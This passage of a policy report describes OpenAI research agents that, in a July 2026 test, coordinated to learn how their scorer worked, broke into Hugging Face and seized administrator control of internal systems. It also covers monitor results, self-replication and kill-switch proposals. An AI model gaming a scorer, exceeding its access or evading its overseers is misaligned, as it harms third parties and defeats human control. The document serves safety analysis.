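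Each agent had a budget that limited how long it could work, so every member of the collective would leave within hours or days. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. The founder was still running later that day, so the two overlapped. Neither Guzmán in Shining Path nor Alice at Gentoo prepared a successor this well.

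The successor was a hub, though far from all work went through it. It set up several large projects and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on July 9 to around 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly picked agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor.

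The successor did make a difference to some projects. An early attempt to find out how the scorer worked had largely fizzled out on July 9. The successor then made this work a priority, chose new agents to run it and told them to recruit helpers. One of the later experiments revealed part of how the scorer worked.

Different agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face at different times. One took the role after making an important breakthrough, and its successor sent some assignments only after the attack had started. Nobody had to appoint these coordinators, because any agent could post a result or propose how to divide the work, and the others could decide whether to follow.

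The agents also had working rules for absences. In one team, agent B was responsible for a file the others needed. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. A teammate, D, had its own copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could replace the file. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later came back and thanked D. The rules worked less well when another agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead.

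The collective also didn't need a leader to give it a cause, although Freeman thinks militant groups often do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so most members arrived with the same problem. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as hoping for information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as giving an assignment or a division of labour as a reason.

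### Five interruptions in July

The collective lost different things at different times.

| Date in July 2026 | What stopped | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | The shared channel and its messages | Models that had learned to look for such a channel |
| 12 | Many agents, including eleven leading coordinators | Other agents, the new board and its files |
| 13 | Access to Hugging Face | The board and a way into OpenAI's own systems |
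| 19–20 | The test, the channels and the agents' accounts | The model weights |
| 23–29 | All use of the internal research models | Locked copies of their weights, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol |

Agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory since May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. Heavy use crashed Artifactory late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and opened a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not yet know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. They dealt with the security problem, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents posted the first message on a new board the following afternoon.

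The agents rebuilt so quickly partly because of their training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for working together through improvised channels, which probably made it easier for later agents to think of this. Replacing Artifactory with a fresh copy erased what the earlier agents had written, but the habit was stored in the model's weights, so every new agent started with it. In a human organization, new recruits usually have to learn such habits from someone.

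The coordinators disappeared at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues asked an AI model to identify the attack's most important coordinators. It named eleven, and all of them were gone by early that morning. The cause is unknown, but the investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing an approaching limit. By morning, there were far fewer messages about Hugging Face.

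But the attack continued. OpenAI's timeline shows that the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's passwords and keys that afternoon, entered its private network late in the evening, and copied some of its source code soon after midnight. The agents could still take difficult steps without their coordinators.

By July 13 the collective also had a new coordinator, an agent called CDA23. That morning, another agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action nobody wanted. CDA23 began signing its messages with a cryptographic key so that the others could check who had told them to wait or go ahead. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed message without checking the signature. Even so, about thirty hours after losing its main coordinators, the group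 was developing a more formal system of authority than it had before.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Some waited for their access to return, and one told the board that its line of work was dead. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory the same day. Hugging Face had ended the attack on itself but had no power over the agents or their board.

Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to July 13, but they noticed that a later set of agents found the board and copied the signing system. OpenAI reports that on July 19 agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control. They could continue the work without any contact with the agents that began it. The collective's files served some of the same functions as bureaucracy in Jordan's theory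 of militant groups, although no one seems to have planned for the files to outlast a whole generation of members.

OpenAI did not notice until July 19, when a security alert led its staff to the test. They began stopping it at 17:37 UTC. Early on July 20 they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day they blocked the test from starting again and cut research agents off from Artifactory. By July 23 the company had stopped all work with the family of research models and locked their weights. On July 29 it shut down one more version that it had just identified. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had run about 5% of the agents, stayed in use.

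Neither report describes any activity by the collective after that, though both came out only a month later. OpenAI took so many measures within ten days that it's impossible to say which were necessary. The earlier interruptions show that some measures were not enough on their own. Taking the channel offline on July 5 and wiping it the next day stopped the agents for about three days, but the tests were paused for most of that time anyway. Losing many agents on July 12 reduced the work but didn't end it.

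The later measures removed shared dependencies, the things every member of a group needs, such as computing power, model weights or a communication channel. A new agent can replace a lost coordinator, but no agent can run without a model. OpenAI could remove them all because it controlled the computers, the weights and the test. If the agents were spread across many operators, no single owner could do the same.

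### Did losing the coordinators matter?

Activity fell after the eleven coordinators stopped, but many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, so the drop alone doesn't show that the collective depended on its coordinators. Suppose 500 agents send 1,000 messages an hour, or two each, and 300 of them stop. If the other 200 carry on exactly as before, they will send 400 messages an hour, and the whole drop will be due to fewer agents running. If they send 250 instead, they are sending fewer messages each, on average, than before, and the loss of the coordinators might be the reason.

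Wijk and colleagues did not make this comparison, and it would not have settled the matter, because members who were about to give up anyway would have posted less with or without coordinators. The attack had produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer, which the investigators think also contributed to the fall. The successor had apparently lost interest already. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, but the agents it sent to look found no connection.

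The finding that all eleven coordinators stopped is also less striking than it sounds, because timing may distort this count much as it distorted Jordan's percentages. The attack was busiest on July 11, so agents active that day had the best chance of being named leading coordinators. An agent that took over on July 12 had fewer agents and less of the attack left to coordinate.

The agents may also have been less well organized than they appear. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. They warn that these models made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

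Before July 12, the successor's share of assignments fell from about 20% to 5% while the board was getting busier, so the collective could grow as one coordinator became less important. But new agents were joining and new coordinators were emerging then, which could have hidden any damage. The scorer project stalled until the successor revived it, which suggests that coordinators mattered more for keeping unrewarding work going than for the total amount of activity.

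A fair test would have stopped only the coordinators, or stopped an equal number of ordinary agents in a similar group for comparison. Nobody could run that test on a live attack, but researchers can easily run it in a laboratory by starting the same team twice and removing a different member each time.

### Removing an agent on purpose

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested something close to the loss of a coordinator, as part of a series of more than 25,000 task runs. In one test, teams of 32 agents lost either a random member or their hub. In another, a quarter of the agents switched to a different AI model. Each time, the quality of the team's work recovered within one round.

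This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every agent in these teams had a tie to every other. The hub had no more ties than anyone else, so removing it cut nobody off. Dochkina also reports the result in a single line, without saying how far quality fell before it recovered. The tasks were artificial, and an AI model graded the answers. The test shows that a fully connected team can easily cope with losing a member, as network theory would predict, but not what would happen to a team whose members could reach each other only through a coordinator.

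A smaller comparison in the same study is more informative about coordinators. It used teams of eight and scored four ways of organizing them on quality and resilience to disruption.

| How the team worked | Quality | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| One agent assigned roles to the rest | 0.640 | 0.774 |
| Agents worked in a fixed order and saw all earlier results | 0.724 | 0.829 |
| Agents announced their plans, then all acted at once | 0.510 | 0.580 |
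| Agents saw records of past tasks, then all acted at once | 0.503 | 0.589 |

Teams with a coordinator were more resilient than the two kinds of team in which all the agents acted at once, even though Dochkina calls the coordinator a single point of failure. The most resilient teams had no coordinator, but each agent could see what the others had finished. Agents on the July message board could also see each other's finished work, which may be one reason the survivors were able to continue. Dochkina doesn't explain how the resilience score was calculated, and teams that did better work also scored higher on resilience, so the two measures may not be independent.

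The effect of letting agents choose their own roles also depended on the model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when they chose their own roles than when they had fixed ones, while agents running on GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. A team of weaker agents may therefore need more structure, and may be harmed more by losing a member if that structure depends on it.

Calling an agent the leader doesn't make it a hub. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that had twelve hours to build a computer game. Some teams had no set structure, some had prescribed roles, and some were told to take assignments from one agent designated as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. Members of Leavitt's star groups could communicate only through the person in the middle, but Anthropic's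 agents all shared a forum, so they could work around their chief executive.

Some coordinators may even do harm. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) tested a coordinator that had no special instructions on how to lead. It read a team's answers, wrote advice to each agent and decided when to stop. It made no difference when the team didn't need coordination, and it made the results worse when the team couldn't recover from its mistakes. Removing such a coordinator would do the team little harm.

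Designers can also plan for losses. In *PANDA* (2026), the system keeps a list of which agents can do each kind of work. If an agent fails, its unfinished tasks go to another agent on the same list. If the list is empty, the agent that noticed the failure looks for a replacement among those it knows, and then asks more widely. This succession rule doesn't depend on a central coordinator. The July agents improvised something similar when D stepped in for B.

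### Agents that stay but make mistakes

Unlike a missing agent, a faulty one keeps sending messages, which the other agents may believe. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) used two methods to corrupt members of a team that solved mathematics problems. The team had a planner, a solver and a critic, and got 28% of the problems right when all three were working properly.

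| Corrupted agents | Correct answers, first method | Correct answers, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 20% | 16% |
| Solver and critic | 14% | 14% |
| Solver and planner | 12% | 2% |

A bad planner did far more damage than a bad critic with the second method, but the difference was only two points with the first. The planner's mistakes probably spread further because the other agents built on its plan. If so, an agent's place in the workflow can matter more than how many others it exchanges messages with.

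Coordinator failures seem to be common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined records of agent teams and found 1,702 in which the team's organization caused a failure or made it worse. In 1,379 of these (81%), a moderator or hierarchy chose badly, failed to settle a disagreement or amplified an error. The figure counts only failures, so it doesn't show how often moderators prevented them.

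Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether teams with a leader cope better with faults. In the 2024 study, after one of four agents was corrupted, the group made fewer errors if a leader coordinated the other three than if all four exchanged answers freely. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In matched runs where something went wrong with a message, flat teams failed 32% of the time, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy failed about 95% of the time.

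The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. The flat teams in the second study had an extra route for information to reach the agents that needed it, but they did much better only if that route already carried the information when the fault occurred. An extra route helps when a message goes missing, but it can also spread a mistake when a message is wrong. A leader can stop a mistake from spreading if another agent made it.

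*ResMAS* (2026) only partly fits this account. It found that teams generally became more resilient as they gained agents and links, which suggests that the benefit of extra routes often outweighs the danger. It also found that a team with several levels coped better than one with a single centre, even when the agents had the same instructions. The extra level may have given the team another place to catch errors.

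Adding agents is less useful if they all make the same mistake. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often make identical choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of the project the same name. In another test, agents sharing a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. Agents this similar can easily take over each other's work, but a spare is likely to fail in the same situation as the agent it replaces.

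## Whether AI agents spread across many operators could be shut down

In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its runaway agents because it controlled everything they depended on. Agents running for hundreds of operators would be harder to stop. An operator is whoever runs the computers or holds the accounts that an agent uses, such as a company, a university or someone with a few powerful machines at home. Each operator could shut down only its own agents, and some might not want to.

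Some researchers think authorities could still shut the agents down by cutting off things every agent needs, without having to find each one. Others think that once enough people have copies of a model, authorities could no longer shut down all the agents by acting in one place.

### Acting on what every agent needs

An agent needs computing power, a copy of the model's weights, credentials such as passwords and access keys to get into other systems, and usually somebody's money. A government that gets the big cloud companies to close certain accounts doesn't need to know which agent is coordinating the rest or how many there are.

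*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls these needs "survival dependencies" and lists five kinds of infrastructure behind them: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though it might survive in one region with fewer. Under the paper's plan, authorities would first contain the AI by restricting some of this infrastructure, then remove any remaining copies.

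A few organizations control much of this infrastructure. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI, but accepts that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

| What agents need | Who could withhold it | What would limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
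| Computing power | Cloud companies, data centre owners, electricity suppliers | Models that run on privately owned machines |
| Model weights | The developer | Copies that other people already have |
| Credentials | The companies that issue them | Operators who want their agents to keep access |
| Money | Banks and payment companies | Customers who find the agents useful |

### Copies that nobody can recall

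The main argument on the opposing side is in the last column of the table. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Once a developer has published them, it can't take them back. Even unpublished weights are hard to account for, because training a model leaves many copies on different chips. A developer that deleted every copy would have no reliable way to prove it to a foreign government.

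Nobody would have authority over every operator, either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an organization might believe it had shut down its agents while copies kept running elsewhere. It could still be held responsible for what those copies did. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concludes that "there is no single off switch" once an agent is spreading beyond the computers where it started.

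The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* names six properties that make any system hard to turn off. The system may gain power too fast for people to react, or people may not notice the danger. It may have no single point of failure, or other things people value may depend on it. It may also be able to defend itself or to spread. The essay argues that enough of any one of these properties could make a system hard to turn off, and that spreading is especially hard to fight because a system that spreads tends to gain the other properties too.

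The two sides partly mean different things by "shutdown". Cutting a group of agents off from large data centres could reduce it to a small fraction of its size, which is degradation. Permanently stopping every copy would be collapse, which is much harder to achieve. Whether degradation is enough depends on how much harm the remaining agents could do.

### Emotet and Napster

Emotet was a network of computers infected with malicious software, and its operators sold access to other criminals. The infected computers took instructions from servers the operators controlled. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over those servers. Infected computers around the world then contacted the police instead, and in April a file the police had sent them removed the software. The police did not have to visit each computer, because all of them depended on the same servers.

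Emotet was back by November, with another criminal network, TrickBot, installing new copies of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived a takedown attempt in October 2020. The police had taken Emotet's servers and cleaned its victims' computers, but the software still existed and so did people who could use it.

A computer infected with Emotet did little without instructions, but an AI agent that loses contact with the others can still use its model to decide what to do next. It might carry on alone, as Hezbollah's border units did when they lost contact with their commanders. However, Emotet could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer, while a capable AI model needs expensive hardware, whose owner is more likely to notice that something else is using it.

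Napster let people copy songs directly from each other's computers, but its servers held the list of who had which song. After record companies sued, US courts ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs, and it closed the service in July 2001. Many users moved to systems without a central list, such as Gnutella. AOL, which owned the firm that wrote Gnutella, had withdrawn the program about a day after its release in March 2000, but by then people had copies. Lawsuits later closed companies that distributed file-sharing programs, including Grokster and LimeWire, but the Gnutella network kept running because other programs could still connect to it.

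A published model is like Gnutella in this respect, since its developer can't undo the release. Shutting down AI agents could be easier than stopping file sharing, because running a terabyte of weights requires chips that playing a song doesn't. But it could also be harder, because agents might copy themselves. And while record companies could stay in business despite some illegal file sharing, even a few surviving copies of a sufficiently dangerous AI might be too many.

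### How much hardware a capable model needs

According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Governments could therefore monitor training much more easily than use. Barnett would rather they prevented the training of catastrophically dangerous models altogether, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

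A few chips can't run a large collective, though. Suppose eight chips can run 50 agents at once. A group of 50,000 would then need 8,000 chips, and few places have that many. If the group lost access to large data centres and had only ten eight-chip clusters left, it would shrink to 500 agents. Those 500 might still be dangerous, but they would get much less done.

This protection weakens as AI becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable one in the same time two years from now would take about 1,100 chips at the slow rate and about three at the fast rate. That range is too wide to be much use for planning. Barnett thinks controlling computing power would probably become unworkable if someone could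 train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

A model must also be able to use the hardware it finds. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had reported that models could break into computers and copy themselves without human help. Its results came from controlled tests, which are easier than surviving for months while people try to remove every copy.

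### How many operators would have to cooperate

Even a model that belongs to one company can run in many places. The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* discusses a hypothetical attempt to turn off GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through several services. Microsoft ran its own copies, and both companies probably had unlisted experimental copies. A shutdown can also be reversed by accident. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because users had taught it to produce offensive messages, and a week later it accidentally switched Tay back on.

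The more operators there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to shut down its agents. Suppose 20 operators each run the same number of agents, and each operator has a 95% chance of obeying an order to shut them down. On average, 95% of the agents would stop, but the chance that all 20 operators obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if their decisions are independent. Authorities could therefore expect to weaken the group, but would probably fail to stop every agent.

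A government can act quickly when one company holds a model's weights, as the US Commerce Department did with its June 2026 export control directive on Anthropic's models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the episode shows that the government had to improvise with a tool made for trade. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

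A House bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Secretary could give an order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could have to pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

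The bill would settle who may order a large American developer to act. But it covers companies that make at least $500 million a year, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, so it would miss many of the operators running AI agents. If a developer had published its model's weights, switching off its own service would not stop the copies that others run.

Controls on chips could reach more operators. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. Authorities could stop a chip without knowing which model was on it. Existing versions of this mechanism would need stronger protection against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require it. Chips already sold without the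 mechanism would keep working. Barnett also recommends steering smaller customers towards renting computing power, so the chips stay in large data centres where governments can find them.

*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that advanced AI would be less risky if a changing pool of independent owners trained models together, with each computer holding only part of the model, partly because this would bring new forms of governance. Enough owners could perhaps stop such a model by leaving, but only while nobody had assembled a complete copy. Barnett sees the same technology as a threat, since it could let people train a dangerous model on many small clusters that nobody monitors.

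### How soon anyone would notice

Suppose a group of agents starts with 100 copies and doubles every day, a rate invented for illustration. After a week it has 12,800. If authorities then stop 95% of them, 640 remain, and at the same rate they are back to 12,800 in a little over four days. Stopping 95% after three days, when there were 800 copies, would have left 40. Real growth would slow as the agents ran short of machines or money. Even so, authorities would have to follow a partial shutdown quickly with another, or with measures that stop the survivors from spreading.

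The companies with the most advanced models are trying to react faster. Axios reports that OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company wants shutdowns in severe cases to become fully automatic.

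An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen signs of the agents' message board in late May, more than a month before the managers handling the July security problem knew the board existed.

Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. Axios reports results from the company's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks it had designed. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

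Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agent needs to continue. Salesforce says the halt stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it.

All these procedures work only if the operator has installed them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, and some people running those models will have no monitoring.

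Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for cases where AI systems interact in ways that nobody intended, for instance by competing for resources faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. If an AI circuit breaker failed, it should leave the systems disconnected. If an AI were deliberately resisting control, authorities would instead impose increasingly severe measures, keeping each one in place until they had checked that the AI was contained. Gruetzemacher leaves detection to other researchers, so these proposals begin once someone knows there is a problem.

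### Three last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider extreme measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three, chosen because they might work worldwide and the United States could perhaps take them quickly on its own. Vermeer defines a rogue AI as one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

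The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damaged electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than the hospitals and homes around them. The attack could also destroy the power and communications people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better to cut the power there.

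Shutting down the Internet could keep the AI's copies from spreading or coordinating, but the Internet has few central points where this could be done. Vermeer considered three ways to shut it down.

| Target | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system that chooses routes for data | A limited number of very large network companies carry traffic worldwide | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together |
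| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine are American | Other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI might not need the names |
| Cables and the buildings where networks connect | The busiest 10 to 20 buildings and some groups of undersea cables carry much of the traffic | There are more than 1,000 such buildings, over 600 active or planned cables, and many private links |

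None of these would remove the AI from computers it is already on. People would have to remove it separately, without the Internet to organize the work, while banks, emergency services and factories were also cut off.

The last option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than a nuclear pulse or an Internet shutdown, but nobody has built them. Tight control might leave the second kind too limited to win, but with more freedom it could go rogue itself. Its main advantage over the rogue AI would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

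Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. But the study left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and measures that required long negotiations with other countries, so it doesn't show that action on shared dependencies would fail. Vermeer thinks governments would have better options if they planned together before a crisis than if they acted alone.

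### What officials wanted in RAND's exercise

RAND had already simulated such a crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, who included current and former US officials as well as researchers, played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

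At the start, participants learned of a cyberattack that had taken over vehicles, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants spent much of their time trying to work out who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to close networks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

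A week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. In every exercise, participants tried to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones were vulnerable, who owned them or whether anyone could turn them off selectively. They asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug and for ways to strike back, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then.

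The scenario made that conclusion likely because it began with agents that had already spread everywhere, and it provides no evidence of how probable such a spread is. The more useful finding is that experienced officials wanted to act on shared dependencies but lacked the information to do so. Governments could gather much of that information in advance by keeping records of important machines and agreeing with their owners on how to turn them off.

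### Whether people would accept the cost

The ability to shut down an AI only helps if someone is willing to use it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the problem to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which NASA launched despite warnings about the cold, and to Hurricane Katrina, when the mayor of New Orleans did not order a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived. In both cases, acting early would have had obvious downsides, and if it had worked, there would have been no disaster to show that it was justified. Shutting down an AI would likewise hurt particular customers and shareholders immediately, while the benefit would be an uncertain reduction in risk for everybody. The essay also cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman but could not prevent his return.

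People may also object to a shutdown for personal reasons. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that some of the strongest resistance will come from users who think of an AI as a friend or partner. Barnett worries more broadly about companies, armies and households becoming dependent on AI as they build their routines around it. Barnett's plan would therefore restrict the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

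The June directive shows that officials will sometimes accept the consequences of taking a leading model offline. But customers could still turn to other companies' models, so it was only a mild test of that willingness. Lieu complains that the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". Lieu's bill would let it order a company to slow a model down first, which would be easier to justify while the danger was still unclear.

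Gruetzemacher suggests matching the response to the harm. Authorities would start with measures at a single data centre, then restrict cloud services and networks, and shut down electricity and factories only in the most extreme cases. They would escalate only when the AI was doing about as much damage as the new measures would. Cutting off electricity could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so under this rule authorities would have to wait until the AI was causing comparable harm.

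Preparation could lower that threshold. If a region had reserves of food and medicine and backup power for its hospitals, leaders could close its networks sooner because fewer people would suffer. Gruetzemacher considers such preparation more politically achievable than slowing AI development. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no country has acted on their findings.

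## Whether spreading authority makes oversight last

Someone needs the authority to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system, but people disagree about whether one person should hold it. Some would spread oversight over several members, appointers or bodies, so that removing any one of them doesn't disable it. Others want one head who can act fast and be held accountable for mistakes.

A similar disagreement arose over the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a regulator with five seats. President Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025 because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices struck down that limit and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

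Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the decision in 1787 to have a single president. Most states at the time divided executive power among several people. Alexander Hamilton argued that dividing power slowed government and "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", whereas voters would know whom to blame if one person was in charge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions, such as those on nuclear energy and chemical hazards, should depend on expertise as well as on who holds office. She argued that bipartisan boards make this possible if the president can't fire their members at will.

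Congress can still create boards after the ruling. But if one person can dismiss all five members of a board, that person alone can disable it.

### Which American agencies last

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis traced 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it, or changed its name, location and functions together. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended (59%, though Lewis gives 62%). Their work often continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board took over its remaining duties.

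Lewis used a Cox model, as Price did for militant groups. Agencies ended at about 1.7 times the usual rate when the president was from a different party than the president in office at their creation. They ended at about twice the usual rate when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency's defenders were then less likely to control either. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by the executive branch, as CAISI was.

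A second study of nearly the same agencies, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), tested whether they lasted longer if Congress had shielded them from the president. Lewis modelled the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a coefficient of b multiplies its typical lifetime by e^b.

| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
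|---|---|---|
| Created by law | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limits on how many leaders one party can have | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

The last row counts against the idea that several heads are safer than one. Other things being equal, agencies run by a board lasted half as long as agencies with a single head. Fixed terms raise that ratio only to about 0.8 (0.5 × 1.5), but adding party limits raises it to about 2.5. Lewis suggests that boards were easier targets because critics had long called them slow, inefficient and unable to plan.

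These combined figures are rough. Only 59 of the agencies had fixed terms, and the estimate for fixed terms is the least certain in the table. Only 23 agencies had party limits, and all but one of those were boards, so the data offer little evidence of how party limits would affect an agency with a single head.

Lewis thinks shielded agencies last because Congress stays satisfied with them. A new president can quickly redirect an ordinary agency, perhaps further than Congress would like. A shielded agency changes less and stays closer to what moderate members of Congress want. Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed this part of the argument. But fixed terms and party limits don't make an agency harder to abolish, so their association with longer lifetimes gives his explanation some support. Carpenter and Lewis point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians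 may also keep an agency they dislike because ending it is costly and irreversible.

Lewis measured only whether agencies survived, so a board with no quorum would count as surviving. His data also come from a period when the 1935 decision still protected members of many boards, so fixed terms may do less to help an agency created today survive.

Shielding an agency also causes problems for government as a whole. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football." As president, he complained that transport policy was incoherent and came to support a single department. Lewis warns that as shielded agencies accumulate, voters who elect a new president get less of the change they voted for.

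### How often a board could act

Suppose each seat on an oversight body is vacant 20% of the time. A body with a single head then has someone in charge 80% of the time. A five-member board that needs three members can act whenever three, four or five seats are filled. If vacancies are independent, the chance of that is:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

The board therefore has a quorum 94% of the time. But if one authority empties all the seats at once, the board is either full or empty, and it has a quorum only 80% of the time, which is how often the single head's post is filled.

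Most real boards probably fall between these extremes. In the middle column below, one authority empties every seat 10% of the time, and the other vacancies come from members leaving separately.

| Body | All vacancies independent | Half of vacancies shared | All vacancies shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Three members, needs two | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Five members, needs three | 94% | 89% | 80% |
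| Nine members, needs five | 98% | 90% | 80% |

Going from five members to nine adds only one percentage point in the middle column. A board of any size can't exceed 90%, because all its seats are empty the other 10% of the time. Making vacancies independent would raise the five-member board from 89% to 94%.

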